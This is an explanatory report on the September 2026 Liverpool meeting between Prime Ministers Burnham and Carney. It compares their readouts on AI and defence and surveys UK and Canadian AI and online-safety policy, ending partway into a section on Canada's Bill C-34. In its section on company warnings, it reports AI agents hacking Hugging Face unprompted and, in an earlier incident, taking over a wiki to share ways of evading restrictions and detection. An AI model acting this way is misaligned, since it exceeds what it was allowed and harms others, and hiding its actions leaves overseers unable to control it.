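# The Burnham–Carney meeting of September 2026: AI risks and defence cooperation between the UK and Canada

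## The two governments and their AI policies before the meeting

On 16 September 2026, Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom, and Mark Carney, the Prime Minister of Canada, met in person for the first time. They discussed artificial intelligence and defence at Everton's football stadium in Liverpool and spent the evening watching a match. Each government then published a readout, its own summary of the meeting. Readouts are unsigned and not binding, and no signed text from the meeting has come to light. The available evidence of what the two leaders agreed is limited to these two short summaries, press reports and the governments' later actions.

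### The leaders and their July call

Burnham had been in office for about eight weeks. Previously mayor of Greater Manchester, he became prime minister on 20 July 2026 after the governing Labour Party forced out Keir Starmer and held a leadership race. He was the country's fourth prime minister in four years, according to *Carney to meet UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham for first time* (2026), a Canadian Press report published by paNOW. His programme was mostly domestic: more investment in the regions and less power in Westminster. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, warned that AI would draw his attention abroad, because a few American and Chinese companies build the most advanced systems and Britain could not be sure whether, or on what terms, it would get access to them. Burnham gave AI more weight inside government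 by bringing his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, into the Cabinet.

Carney is an economist who ran the Bank of Canada and then, from 2013 to 2020, the Bank of England. He has led Canada since March 2025.

The two first spoke as prime ministers by telephone on 22 July, two days after Burnham took office, and their offices described the call somewhat differently. The British account, *PM call with Prime Minister Carney* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), covers defence for much of its length and does not mention AI. Burnham welcomed Canada's arrival as an observer in the Global Combat Air Programme, the British, Italian and Japanese project to build a new fighter aircraft. The leaders also agreed to step up work between two proposals for joint defence finance, one backed by Canada and the other by Britain. They touched on trade, and Burnham said he hoped to host Carney, a fellow Everton supporter,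 at a game.

The Canadian account, from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, listed AI among the areas in which the two countries were already working together more closely, along with defence and security, energy, and critical minerals. It put trade between them at $85 billion a year and recorded both leaders' support for Ukraine, but left out the fighter, the finance schemes and the football. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but an office may leave a subject out of a readout because it doesn't care to publicise it, or include one because it belongs on a standard list.

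Carney's office listed the same four areas in September when it announced the Liverpool meeting, paNOW reported. The Canadian side had therefore named AI as a theme of the relationship in July, well before the alarm of early September that might seem to have prompted the discussion.

### Why Carney was looking to Europe

Carney visited Liverpool during a three-day European trip prompted mainly by Canada's worsening relations with the United States. Trade talks between the two countries broke down in late August, and Canadian counter-tariffs on billions of dollars of American goods took effect on 8 September. Carney had already been seeking closer ties in Europe and elsewhere as relations with the US worsened, and his itinerary included a speech to the European Parliament in Strasbourg. The EU's ambassador in Ottawa said that Carney and EU officials wanted to work out a new partnership there.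 On the day of the Liverpool meeting, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, proposed that Canada become the EU's first "associate member", according to Al Jazeera's *UK and Canada discuss AI risks and defence ties* (2026), which the Dominican Republic Post republished. Britain left the EU in 2020, so Carney had to pursue closer ties with it separately.

### Frontier AI and the two institutes

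Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier a year ago may be ordinary now. Because the same model can write software, summarise a medical file or look for weaknesses in a computer network, a government that wants to know how dangerous it is has to test it for many things.

In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute ("the UK institute" from here on), a government body, does that testing and studies the risks of advanced models. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and some reporters still use the old name. Cavanaugh and Singer compare its work to crash-testing a car before it goes on sale. They also report that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to the Mythos models in 2026 from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. The institute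 has also convened more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science.

Carmakers must submit to safety rules, but no British law requires AI companies to show the UK institute anything, so it tests only what they agree to hand over.

Canada's counterpart is the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Justin Trudeau's government launched in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. It is younger and smaller than the UK's institute, and it mainly researches the risks of advanced AI.

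### The companies' warnings

In the days before the Liverpool meeting, people inside the leading AI companies were saying publicly that their industry was moving too fast, as some had been since the summer. On 28 July the blogger Manton Reece (2026) quoted "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories, which said that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight.

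In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without a person directing them. Researchers later found an earlier incident that OpenAI had kept quiet about, in which agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used it to swap tips on getting round restrictions and avoiding detection. Nolan (2026) recounts both cases in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. They are probably the firmest evidence in the debate, since they concern things that AI systems had already done.

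In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By superintelligence he meant systems far beyond human ability. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want.

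The exchange reached the House of Commons the same day, 9 September. According to a Press Association report carried by AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a *Financial Times* story that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute. Burnham accepted that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also be a source of solutions. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD asking for a multinational treaty on the development of superintelligence.

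On 12 September the argument moved up to the chief executives. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay of 3,800 words called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, traces his growing concern to what the industry calls recursive self-improvement: models help to build better models, which then help to build the next ones, until companies can no longer keep control of the process. He also cited the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. His plan had three steps:

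1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access, on the same footing as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards that limit how fast they advance.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, beginning where everyone's interests coincide, for instance with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

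Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unilaterally, and promised that the evaluators could publish without its editorial control. The other two steps required rivals and governments to act. Amodei thought that even a couple of years of slower development would give researchers time to reduce the danger. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX was spending heavily on AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development should slow. They said so in social media posts, without committing to a specific amount or date.

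Burnham's spokesperson responded to this debate a few days before Carney arrived. The spokesperson said it was good that the companies building the most advanced systems were "now talking openly about the risks as well as the opportunities", but that policy had to be "grounded in evidence rather than speculation". Al Jazeera reported that the spokesperson also said existing regulation might not remain sufficient as AI grew more capable.

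In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson did not say which warnings Downing Street had in mind. A demand for evidence is a serious challenge to Hubinger's 10%, a personal judgement that no test can confirm or refute in advance. It hardly affects the Hugging Face break-in, which the company responsible disclosed. The Cabinet Office had used similar language on 9 September, when it promised to keep testing the most advanced models and to base policy on the results. It pointed out that only the week before, the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release. On this view, evidence largely means the institute's findings, which leaves the government in the awkward position of depending on the companies for access to their models. If the *Financial Times* story was right, one of the firms warning about AI had just withheld its newest model from the institute. In the reply quoted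 by the Press Association, the Cabinet Office mentioned close collaboration with Anthropic but did not address the story directly.

The warnings could also be read as serving the companies' own interests. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in a listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and talk of world-changing power could appeal to investors. Coxon anticipated this charge and denied that it was a marketing stunt. His denial is easier to believe than an executive's because he was leaving. Later in the month, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported the views of analysts and former government evaluators. They said the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules in an unregulated market. These suspicions about motive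 may well be correct, but the warnings could still be true.

### The law in each country

Neither country had a law dedicated to AI when the leaders met. Canada had come closer to one. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which Trudeau's government put before parliament in 2022, would have placed duties on those who build or run "high-impact" AI systems. It was still a bill in January 2025, when Trudeau had parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and kills whatever bills are unfinished, and this one died with the rest. Canada fell back on privacy law and a voluntary code for industry. Al Jazeera reported on 16 September 2026 that nobody had revived the measure, and no report of a replacement bill between then and early December has surfaced. (The government's "AI for All" strategy is a policy document and creates no legal duties.)

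In a March 2023 policy paper, Britain's Conservative government of the time decided against a general AI law and left existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors. The medicines regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medical devices, and the financial regulator with AI in banking. This works reasonably well for products with one use, but frontier models aren't confined to one sector, and under this arrangement no regulator is responsible for deciding whether a company may train or release one.

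Burnham's ministers gave differing signals about changing this. On the day of the Liverpool meeting, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that ministers were examining how the existing framework needed to respond and were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He sounded much less open at the Labour conference soon afterwards, where he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

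The copyright argument is weak. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer in Britain may train a model on material that it owns or has licensed. If it copies material without a licence, it risks a civil suit from the owners, but the law does not prohibit training outright. The closest test in the British courts, Getty Images' case against the image-generation company Stability AI, left the question open. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. A rule about copying would also not affect models that American companies train at home and sell in Britain.

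By early December the government had announced a package of protective measures (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), but it had introduced no bill on frontier AI. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, argued against one. He said that Britain still relied on sector-based oversight (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026) and that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

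His main reason was that the leading models come from abroad, and a country that regulates them alone might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. He opposed even a legal duty to submit models for independent testing before release. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had just called for such testing to become the norm, though that would not necessarily require a law. *The Guardian* reported that officials also feared the UK institute might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. If they are right, the government has a reason not to legislate on the evidence it receives, because doing so could end the voluntary arrangement that supplies it. Byrne disagreed with Reynolds that Britain had so little room to act. He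 said Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

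## What the two leaders agreed in Liverpool

Burnham and Carney talked for about 45 minutes in the directors' clubroom at Hill Dickinson Stadium, Everton's new ground, before a League Cup tie against Wolverhampton Wanderers. The fullest account of the evening is Barlow's Press Association report, *Andy Burnham joined by Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney at Everton match*. Both men wore the Alzheimer's Society's forget-me-not. Burnham's father, who had Alzheimer's disease, had died earlier that week, and Carney had lost his own father to the same illness.

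As photographers took pictures at the start of the meeting, Burnham named defence and AI as areas in which the two could work together, and Carney spoke of a chance to "build together" in areas including values around AI. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada seeks full membership in U.K.-led military coalition* (2026), a Canadian Press story, adds trade to Burnham's list and quotes him on recent "positive developments in that direction", which he did not specify. These remarks apparently came before the talks, so they can only show what the two men expected to discuss. The readouts are the source for what they agreed.

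### Readouts and firmer kinds of agreement

A readout comes from only one government, so the other is not responsible for its wording. Carney's website lists readouts on a separate page from statements and news releases, and the French version calls them *comptes rendus* (accounts). Downing Street publishes its readouts as press releases.

A joint statement is a single text that both governments issue, so both have accepted its wording and neither can later claim to have understood something else. Britain and Canada issued one about their two defence finance schemes at the NATO summit in Ankara in the summer of 2026. paNOW's *Canada seeks full membership in U.K.-led military coalition* (2026), an earlier version of the Canadian Press story, quotes a promise in it to "seek opportunities to co-operate closely and ensure complementarity", which is hardly firmer than a readout.

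Leaders may also sign such a text. In Kyiv, a few weeks before the Liverpool meeting, Burnham and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a joint declaration on AI. It covers AI-enabled military capabilities, according to *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A memorandum of understanding usually gives more detail about what each side intends to do, but governments word it to avoid legal obligations. The Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States rested on one. It covered nuclear energy, quantum technology, and joint work on AI research and standards (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*).

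A treaty normally binds a country in international law only after that country has ratified it. When Carney met Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, in September 2025, they discussed the treaty admitting Britain to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact. Canada had not yet ratified that treaty.

A document's legal force depends on more than its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting, signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, were a binding agreement. The court distinguished the minutes, which listed commitments the governments had accepted, from a mere account of a discussion. The two Liverpool readouts are unsigned accounts of a discussion, and they differ in what they list.

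### The two readouts compared

Both governments published short readouts of the meeting. The Canadian one, *Prime Minister Carney meets with Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), came out first. Its page is timestamped 16:09, presumably Ottawa time, which would be 21:09 in Liverpool. The British one, *PM meeting with Prime Minister Carney of Canada* (10 Downing Street, 2026), followed at 22:47.

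| Subject | British readout | Canadian readout |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | The leaders discussed its "opportunities and challenges" | They agreed to deepen cooperation on "frontier technologies", including safe and responsible AI |
| Technology sector | They agreed on the importance of governments and the sector working together on "shared concerns" | No mention |
| Online safety | An aim of that work with the sector | No mention |
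| Global Combat Air Programme | Burnham welcomed Canada as the first observer | The leaders discussed opportunities for defence industrial cooperation |
| Multilateral Defence Mechanism and the defence bank | The leaders discussed the "complementary work" of the two | No mention |
| Joint Expeditionary Force | No mention | Carney announced that Canada had applied to join and welcomed British support |
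| Suffield, the British Army's training base in Alberta | No mention | The two countries continue to work toward a new permanent arrangement |
| European partners | The leaders emphasised building similarly close ties, particularly on trade and defence | No mention |
| Economic cooperation | No separate mention | The leaders emphasised strengthening it |

The readouts overlap on only two specific subjects, the fighter programme and AI, but the two offices reported different things about them. Downing Street said Burnham welcomed a step Canada had taken in July, while Carney's office mentioned future industrial cooperation, which presumably means work for Canadian companies.

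A subject missing from one readout may still have been discussed at the meeting. Carney's office left the two defence finance schemes out of its readout, but Canadian officials discussed them with reporters the same day. One senior official, speaking on condition of anonymity, was very confident of an agreement to combine the two proposals in a joint institution, paNOW reported. Downing Street's readout mentioned the schemes but called their work complementary, much as the Ankara statement had, and gave no hint that a merger was under discussion. Both offices may have left out the merger simply because governments often keep ongoing negotiations out of their published texts.

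Canada's application to the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led military coalition of ten countries, was the most newsworthy item of the day. Downing Street's account of the meeting did not mention it, so the published evidence from the meeting that Britain supported the application is Carney's thanks for that support in the Canadian account. British officials had no obvious reason to object to that statement, and they may have omitted the application because the nine other members also had an interest in it.

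Carney's office wrote that "Canada and the UK" were working on a new arrangement for the Suffield base, but most of the surrounding sentences in the readout have the two prime ministers as their subject. The leaders may never have discussed the arrangement. Officials sometimes use a readout to publicise a project, and this sentence looks like an example.

On AI, the British readout refers to governments in general working with the technology sector, not to any arrangement specific to Britain and Canada. The Canadian readout refers to the two countries doing more together and does not mention companies. It also covers a wider subject, "frontier technologies", which could include quantum computing as well as AI. The two statements are compatible, and the leaders may well have agreed to both, but the evidence for each comes from only one government's readout.

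Neither office mentioned Ukraine, which had featured in the Canadian account of the July call. Both left out the United States too, although the quarrel with Washington was the main reason for Carney's trip and Burnham was due to meet President Trump the following week. On AI, neither office named a company, a model, a sum of money, a deadline or an official who would take the work forward. They also did not mention the UK or Canadian institute, the two bodies best placed to do it.

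All this came out of a 45-minute meeting that included time for photographs. The readouts together cover about eight subjects. An even split would have given AI five or six minutes, though the leaders surely didn't divide the time evenly.

### How much each verb commits a government

Officials choose the verbs in a readout with care, and the ones used in Liverpool run from almost no commitment to a modest one:

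- **"Discussed"** records only that a subject came up. It is compatible with complete disagreement. Downing Street used it for the defence finance schemes and for AI's opportunities and challenges, and Carney's office used it for industrial work on the fighter.
- **"Welcomed"** means public approval of something that somebody has already done. It requires no action, though it makes a change of mind more embarrassing. Burnham could not easily oppose Canada's place as an observer after welcoming it.
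- **"Agreed on the importance of"** records a shared opinion. A government that never spoke to a technology company again could still hold that doing so was important. This is the British wording on AI companies and online safety.
- **"Agreed to deepen"** is about future action, so a government could in principle fail to do it. In practice failure would be hard to show, because the Canadian readout has no baseline and no date. One extra meeting between officials would count as deeper cooperation.

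The announcement that Canada "has formally applied" to the Joint Expeditionary Force reports a completed act, which anyone with access to the coalition's correspondence could check. It was the firmest item to come out of the meeting, but Canada made the decision itself and needed no agreement in Liverpool. The firmest wording on AI is also Canadian: Canada promised to do more, without specifying how much.

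Even the word "agreed" may mean less than it appears to. Carney's office ended its readout by saying that the two men had "agreed to remain in close contact", the same words it had used to end its account of his September 2025 meeting with Starmer. Downing Street ended both of its own readouts by saying that the leaders looked forward to speaking again soon. Nobody would think such endings had been negotiated. The sentence on frontier technologies has more content, but it comes immediately before the line about close contact and uses the same verb.

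### What changed since September 2025

The readouts from that earlier meeting, held in London on 26 September 2025, also differ in emphasis. Downing Street's account, *PM meeting with Prime Minister Carney of Canada* (2025), covered Russian incursions into the airspace of Poland, Romania and Estonia near the start and trade near the end. The Canadian Prime Minister's office opened its account with the economic relationship and ratification of the trade pact, and mentioned the Russian incursions late.

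Each office also credited its own leader with the strongest statements. Downing Street wrote that Starmer had insisted that Hamas disarm and release its hostages, while Carney's office attributed the same demand to Carney. Both men probably made it. The offices did the same in 2026, when the British text had Burnham doing the welcoming and the Canadian text had Carney doing the announcing.

AI appears in both of the 2026 readouts but in neither of those from 2025. Carney and Starmer had already dealt with the subject before their London meeting, in more concrete terms than anything published after Liverpool, though the alarm of early September 2026 could make it seem new. At earlier talks, according to the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, they discussed a partnership agreement between the Canadian and British institutes to strengthen their existing work on AI safety and security. They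 also launched a cyber security fund, with an initial joint investment of $5.7 million over five years, to help civil society groups at high risk and counter digital repression by states across borders.

In the published record, the two governments gave details about AI at one set of talks, left it out at the next in September 2025, and returned to it in 2026 in looser language. A first meeting of 45 minutes was perhaps never likely to produce more. Cooperation had not stopped when AI was left out in 2025, which is a reason not to read too much into the gaps in the Liverpool texts.

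### How the press reported the meeting

Most people who heard about the meeting did not read either readout, so what they learned depended on the outlet and on which one its reporter had used.

Reuters filed a story from Ottawa that drew on the Canadian readout and covered only defence. The Straits Times published it as *Canada applies to join UK-led military coalition* (2026), with a time equivalent to 21:58 in Britain, 49 minutes before Downing Street posted its own readout. *Canada formally applies to join UK-led Joint Expeditionary Force* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also drew on the Canadian readout and left out AI, although the readout had a sentence on it. The Press Association quoted the British readout at length on defence, but on AI it reported only that the leaders had discussed opportunities and challenges, omitting their agreement about technology companies.

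Other reports made the outcome sound firmer than it was. The headline of The Brussels Times' *Canada joins European defense alliance Joint Expeditionary Force* (2026) is wrong, because Canada had only applied to join, as the story's first sentence makes clear. The last line presents an agreement to deepen cooperation on AI as work already under way. The two countries do already work together through existing ties between their institutes, but Carney's office announced only the agreement to deepen cooperation.

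Al Jazeera made the most consequential change. Its story, which the Dominican Republic Post republished, attributes to Burnham's office the view that governments and the technology sector "must partner to ensure online safety and counter the risks of AI". The office's own wording was milder, recording agreement that it was important to work together to "address shared concerns". The word "risk" appears in neither readout. The British text refers to "challenges" and "concerns", and the Canadian text uses the phrase "safe and responsible".

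The word probably came from the spokesperson's earlier remarks about AI companies and risk, which Al Jazeera quoted two paragraphs further on, and from Burnham's acknowledgement of risks to national security in the Commons the week before. A journalist writing that evening could reasonably assume that the shared concerns were these risks, and may have been right. But attributing that assumption to the Prime Minister's Office presented the journalist's interpretation as an official position. The next section discusses what the phrase covered.

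A second misreading, that the leaders wanted technology companies as partners in defence, came from condensed reporting. Reuters ran a separate story on AI whose headline, judging by the wording of a link to it, was close to the British readout and mentioned "AI challenges" and cooperation on online safety. The link is in a digest of about sixty words on the site BriefTea. *Britain and Canada agree to work together on AI and online safety* says the leaders stressed the need for companies and governments to tackle shared concerns, "alongside plans to deepen their military ties".

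That sentence could mean that military ties were a second subject of the meeting, which is what the readouts support, or that they are something else governments and companies should work on together. Al Jazeera's headline, which pairs AI risks with defence ties, leaves a similar impression on someone who reads no further. Neither outlet claimed that the partnership with technology companies extended to defence.

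The official texts do not support that idea. The British readout covers defence and AI in separate paragraphs and mentions the technology sector only in the AI paragraph. The Canadian readout does not mention the technology sector. Its closest link between the subjects is a sentence describing Suffield, a military base, as a place to test "cutting-edge technology", but that sentence does not mention AI or the companies that make it. Burnham's government could link AI to defence openly when it wanted to, as it had just done with Ukraine.

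### Whether such wording matters

A sceptic can make a good case that the AI sentences were empty. They contain nothing anyone could check, so neither government could be shown to have broken them. The two offices recorded the agreement differently, which suggests that neither thought the exact terms important. An unsigned sentence in a press release also seems a poor thing to rely on, given that firmer documents have come to little. The memorandum behind the Tech Prosperity Deal was far more detailed than anything from Liverpool, and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. It still stalled, partly over Britain's tax on digital services and its online safety rules, and Kirkwood described its revival as only partial more than a year later.

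The case on the other side is that a published line from the prime minister helps civil servants, who have more possible projects than time, to choose between projects and justify the choice to their finance ministry. It also gives them a reason to call their counterparts abroad. Leaders' talks already generate a lot of paperwork. The Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister, logged a briefing note titled *Telephone Call with Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) on 21 July, the day before a largely congratulatory call. The public record gives only the note's title and handling details, so it doesn't show how officials used earlier readouts. But whoever prepares the next such note will almost certainly look up what the leaders last agreed in public, which includes AI.

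The second argument works better for the Canadian sentence than for the British one. Each country has an institute for this work and the two were already collaborating, so an official at either could quote "agreed to deepen cooperation" when asking for staff or a joint project. The British sentence, which records agreement that the work is important, has no obvious recipient because several departments and regulators deal with technology companies. None of them could tell from it whether to begin or what to ask the companies for.

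The two governments agreed on an AI security partnership in October 2026, a few weeks after the match. This fits the view that leaders' words direct officials, but doesn't prove it, since officials could have been preparing the partnership before Burnham and Carney met in the clubroom.

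## What the leaders meant by AI risks and online safety

Neither office defined "shared concerns", online safety or "safe and responsible" AI in its readout. These terms could cover at least four problems: harm to people who use online services, deliberate misuse of AI, loss of control over AI systems, and dependence on foreign suppliers. Different officials would be responsible for each. Regulators handle harm to users, while police and security agencies deal with misuse. Loss of control is still mostly a research subject, and dependence is a matter for industrial policy.

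### Four kinds of risk

Harm to users means injury people suffer through content or services they come across in ordinary use, whether or not anyone intended it. Protecting users, especially children, from such harm is usually called online safety. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a guide from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, mentions reports of chatbots encouraging people to harm themselves or take their own lives. Many people are exposed to chatbots. According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), children use them more than adults do, and some in both groups turn to them for companionship.

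Before Liverpool, the two leaders had mostly left this subject to their ministers. Carney's government had introduced an online safety bill in June. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records a statement to the Commons on 8 September by Lisa Nandy, Britain's Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Officials had spent three months working with Apple and Google on ways to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their phones. Nandy thought the companies' proposals fell short, and promised a law requiring protections on the devices. Her statement did not deal with chatbots.

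Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. A gang might, for example, use a model to find a way into a hospital's software. Misuse can also be an online safety problem. In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make millions of sexualised images of women and children without consent, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. Burnham was probably thinking of cyberattacks and similar misuse when he told the Commons on 9 September that AI posed risks to national security, though he named no particular threat. When Carney warned in June that AI "could be weaponised against us", he was talking about suppliers rather than this kind of misuse.

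Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face was a small-scale warning; in a full loss of control, nobody could stop the agents even after noticing them. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) published the transcript of a parliamentary hearing on 30 November at which he distinguished AI "handing cyber-criminals and our adversaries a new toolkit" from companies using AI to improve AI with no humans involved. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that by then Burnham was calling for a rule that humans must always retain control. In September his spokesperson had only asked for evidence rather than speculation. Press reports of Carney's two big AI speeches, in June and on 14 September, do not mention loss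 of control.

Dependence is a different kind of risk because it can exist even when the technology works as its makers intend. A country that relies on foreign models, chips and data centres is exposed if a supplier or its government cuts off access or changes the terms. Carney had said more about dependence than about the other three risks combined. Burnham faced the same problem with access to American models, but no remark he made about it before the meeting has been found.

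Burnham and Carney seem to have arrived with different worries. Of the four risks, the British readout clearly includes only harm to users, since it gives online safety as an aim. Misuse is a reasonable guess, given Burnham's answer in the Commons. The Canadian sentence about "frontier technologies" fits dependence better, and Carney's remark to the cameras about "values around AI" echoed his June complaint about foreign products. Loss of control is the hardest to find in either text, although it had dominated the news for a week.

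### Carney's "AI for All" strategy

Carney launched "AI for All", Canada's national AI strategy, at Toronto General Hospital on 4 June 2026. It is mainly an economic plan. *Carney pitches Canada's AI for All strategy to global investors* (Jones, 2026) lists its targets: an extra C$200 billion of growth, 250,000 new AI-related jobs within five years, and a rise in AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. The government also promised a public supercomputer, cloud computing under Canadian control, and AI training for a million students.

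Carney warned about foreign platforms at the launch of Canada's AI strategy in June. South China Morning Post's *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance* (2026) quotes him as saying that Canada was "highly dependent on foreign suppliers for the infrastructure that powers AI". He thought foreigners could obtain Canadians' data, sell them products that shaped their lives "without reflecting our values", and tilt the market against Canadian firms, while Canada had no leverage. ABC News' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026) connects this with his Davos speech in January, where he accused great powers of using economic integration to bully smaller countries. The June warning extended that argument from supply chains to software. He feared political pressure rather than an attack by an AI system. In a trade dispute, for example, a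 government might tell its cloud companies to restrict a neighbour's service.

The strategy calls for building key capabilities at home where possible, and otherwise working with trusted allies or buying what is on the market. It also proposes a coalition of democracies that would pool research, talent, computing power and government purchasing. Carney pointed to a commercial example, the Canadian AI company Cohere's takeover of the German firm Aleph Alpha, which created a business worth about US$20 billion with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. On 14 September, two days before he met Burnham, he told investors in Toronto that "strategic autonomy" now included partnerships in AI. Canada's promise in Liverpool to deepen cooperation on frontier technologies looks like the same policy applied to Britain.

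If the plan raises adoption fivefold while the best models remain American, Canada will depend on the United States more than it does now, at least until its own suppliers catch up. Lee (2026), in *Do Neoliberals Dream of AI Growth?*, made a broader criticism from the left in July, arguing that Carney claims to defend digital sovereignty but that his approach entrenches American technology giants, along with Canada's own telecoms oligopolies, as the owners of critical infrastructure. Britain can't do much to reduce Canada's dependence on American companies because, by its own AI minister's account, it can't build the most powerful models either. It does have strong expertise in testing models, which Canada could use. The two countries might also bargain better together, but they would still be buying from the same few companies.

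### What the UK Online Safety Act requires

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates online services and lets the companies that run them decide what to do about individual posts. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), explains that it applies to search engines and to "user-to-user" services, where people share content with one another. Operators must have systems that protect all users from illegal content and under-18s from harmful content. They must act in advance against a list of "priority offences", including terrorism and child sexual abuse. If children are likely to use a service, its operator must keep them away from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

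Ofcom enforces these rules. It writes codes of practice and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can also ask a court to have a service blocked. The illegal content duties took effect in March 2025, and Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027.

Parliament wrote the act before chatbots became common, and it has no category for them. A chatbot comes under it only by fitting one of the existing categories or by being part of a service that does. Ofcom lists three conditions that together leave a chatbot outside:

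- people can interact only with the chatbot itself, and not with other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

Coverage therefore depends on how a company has built its product, and hardly at all on how much harm the product could do. An assistant that searches the web may count as a search service, but a companion app that answers only from its own model does not, even if a teenager talks to it every night. The Grok affair exposed this gap. CREATe, a British research centre, explained that Ofcom investigated X, the social network where the images spread, but decided in February not to investigate xAI over the separate Grok app. In March, two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), conceded in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the act's application to generative AI was "uneven".

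Two further acts became law on 29 April 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes both in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services" to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of such services to commit priority offences. It also makes it a crime for individuals or companies to create or supply tools designed to generate child abuse images or fake intimate images. The power over AI services, including chatbots, has no effect until ministers make regulations under it, and Osborne Clarke thought the act had only laid the groundwork.

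The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act gives ministers power to restrict children's access to online services. Starmer's government said in June that it would use this power to ban social media companies from serving under-16s and to keep under-18s away from some AI chatbots (UK Government, 2026). Slaughter and May's *UK to ban social media for under 16s* lists "romantic companion" chatbots that simulate sexual relationships among the targets. Osborne Clarke reported that ministers aimed to make the regulations by Christmas, to take effect in spring 2027. Ofcom's head of online safety worried that companies might treat the announcements as a reason to wait. Griffiths (2026), in *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, reminded them on 28 August that their existing duties had not changed.

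### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada had no equivalent law in force when the leaders met. An earlier bill, the Online Harms Act, lapsed along with the AI bill when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Carney's government introduced a new bill, the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), on 10 June 2026.

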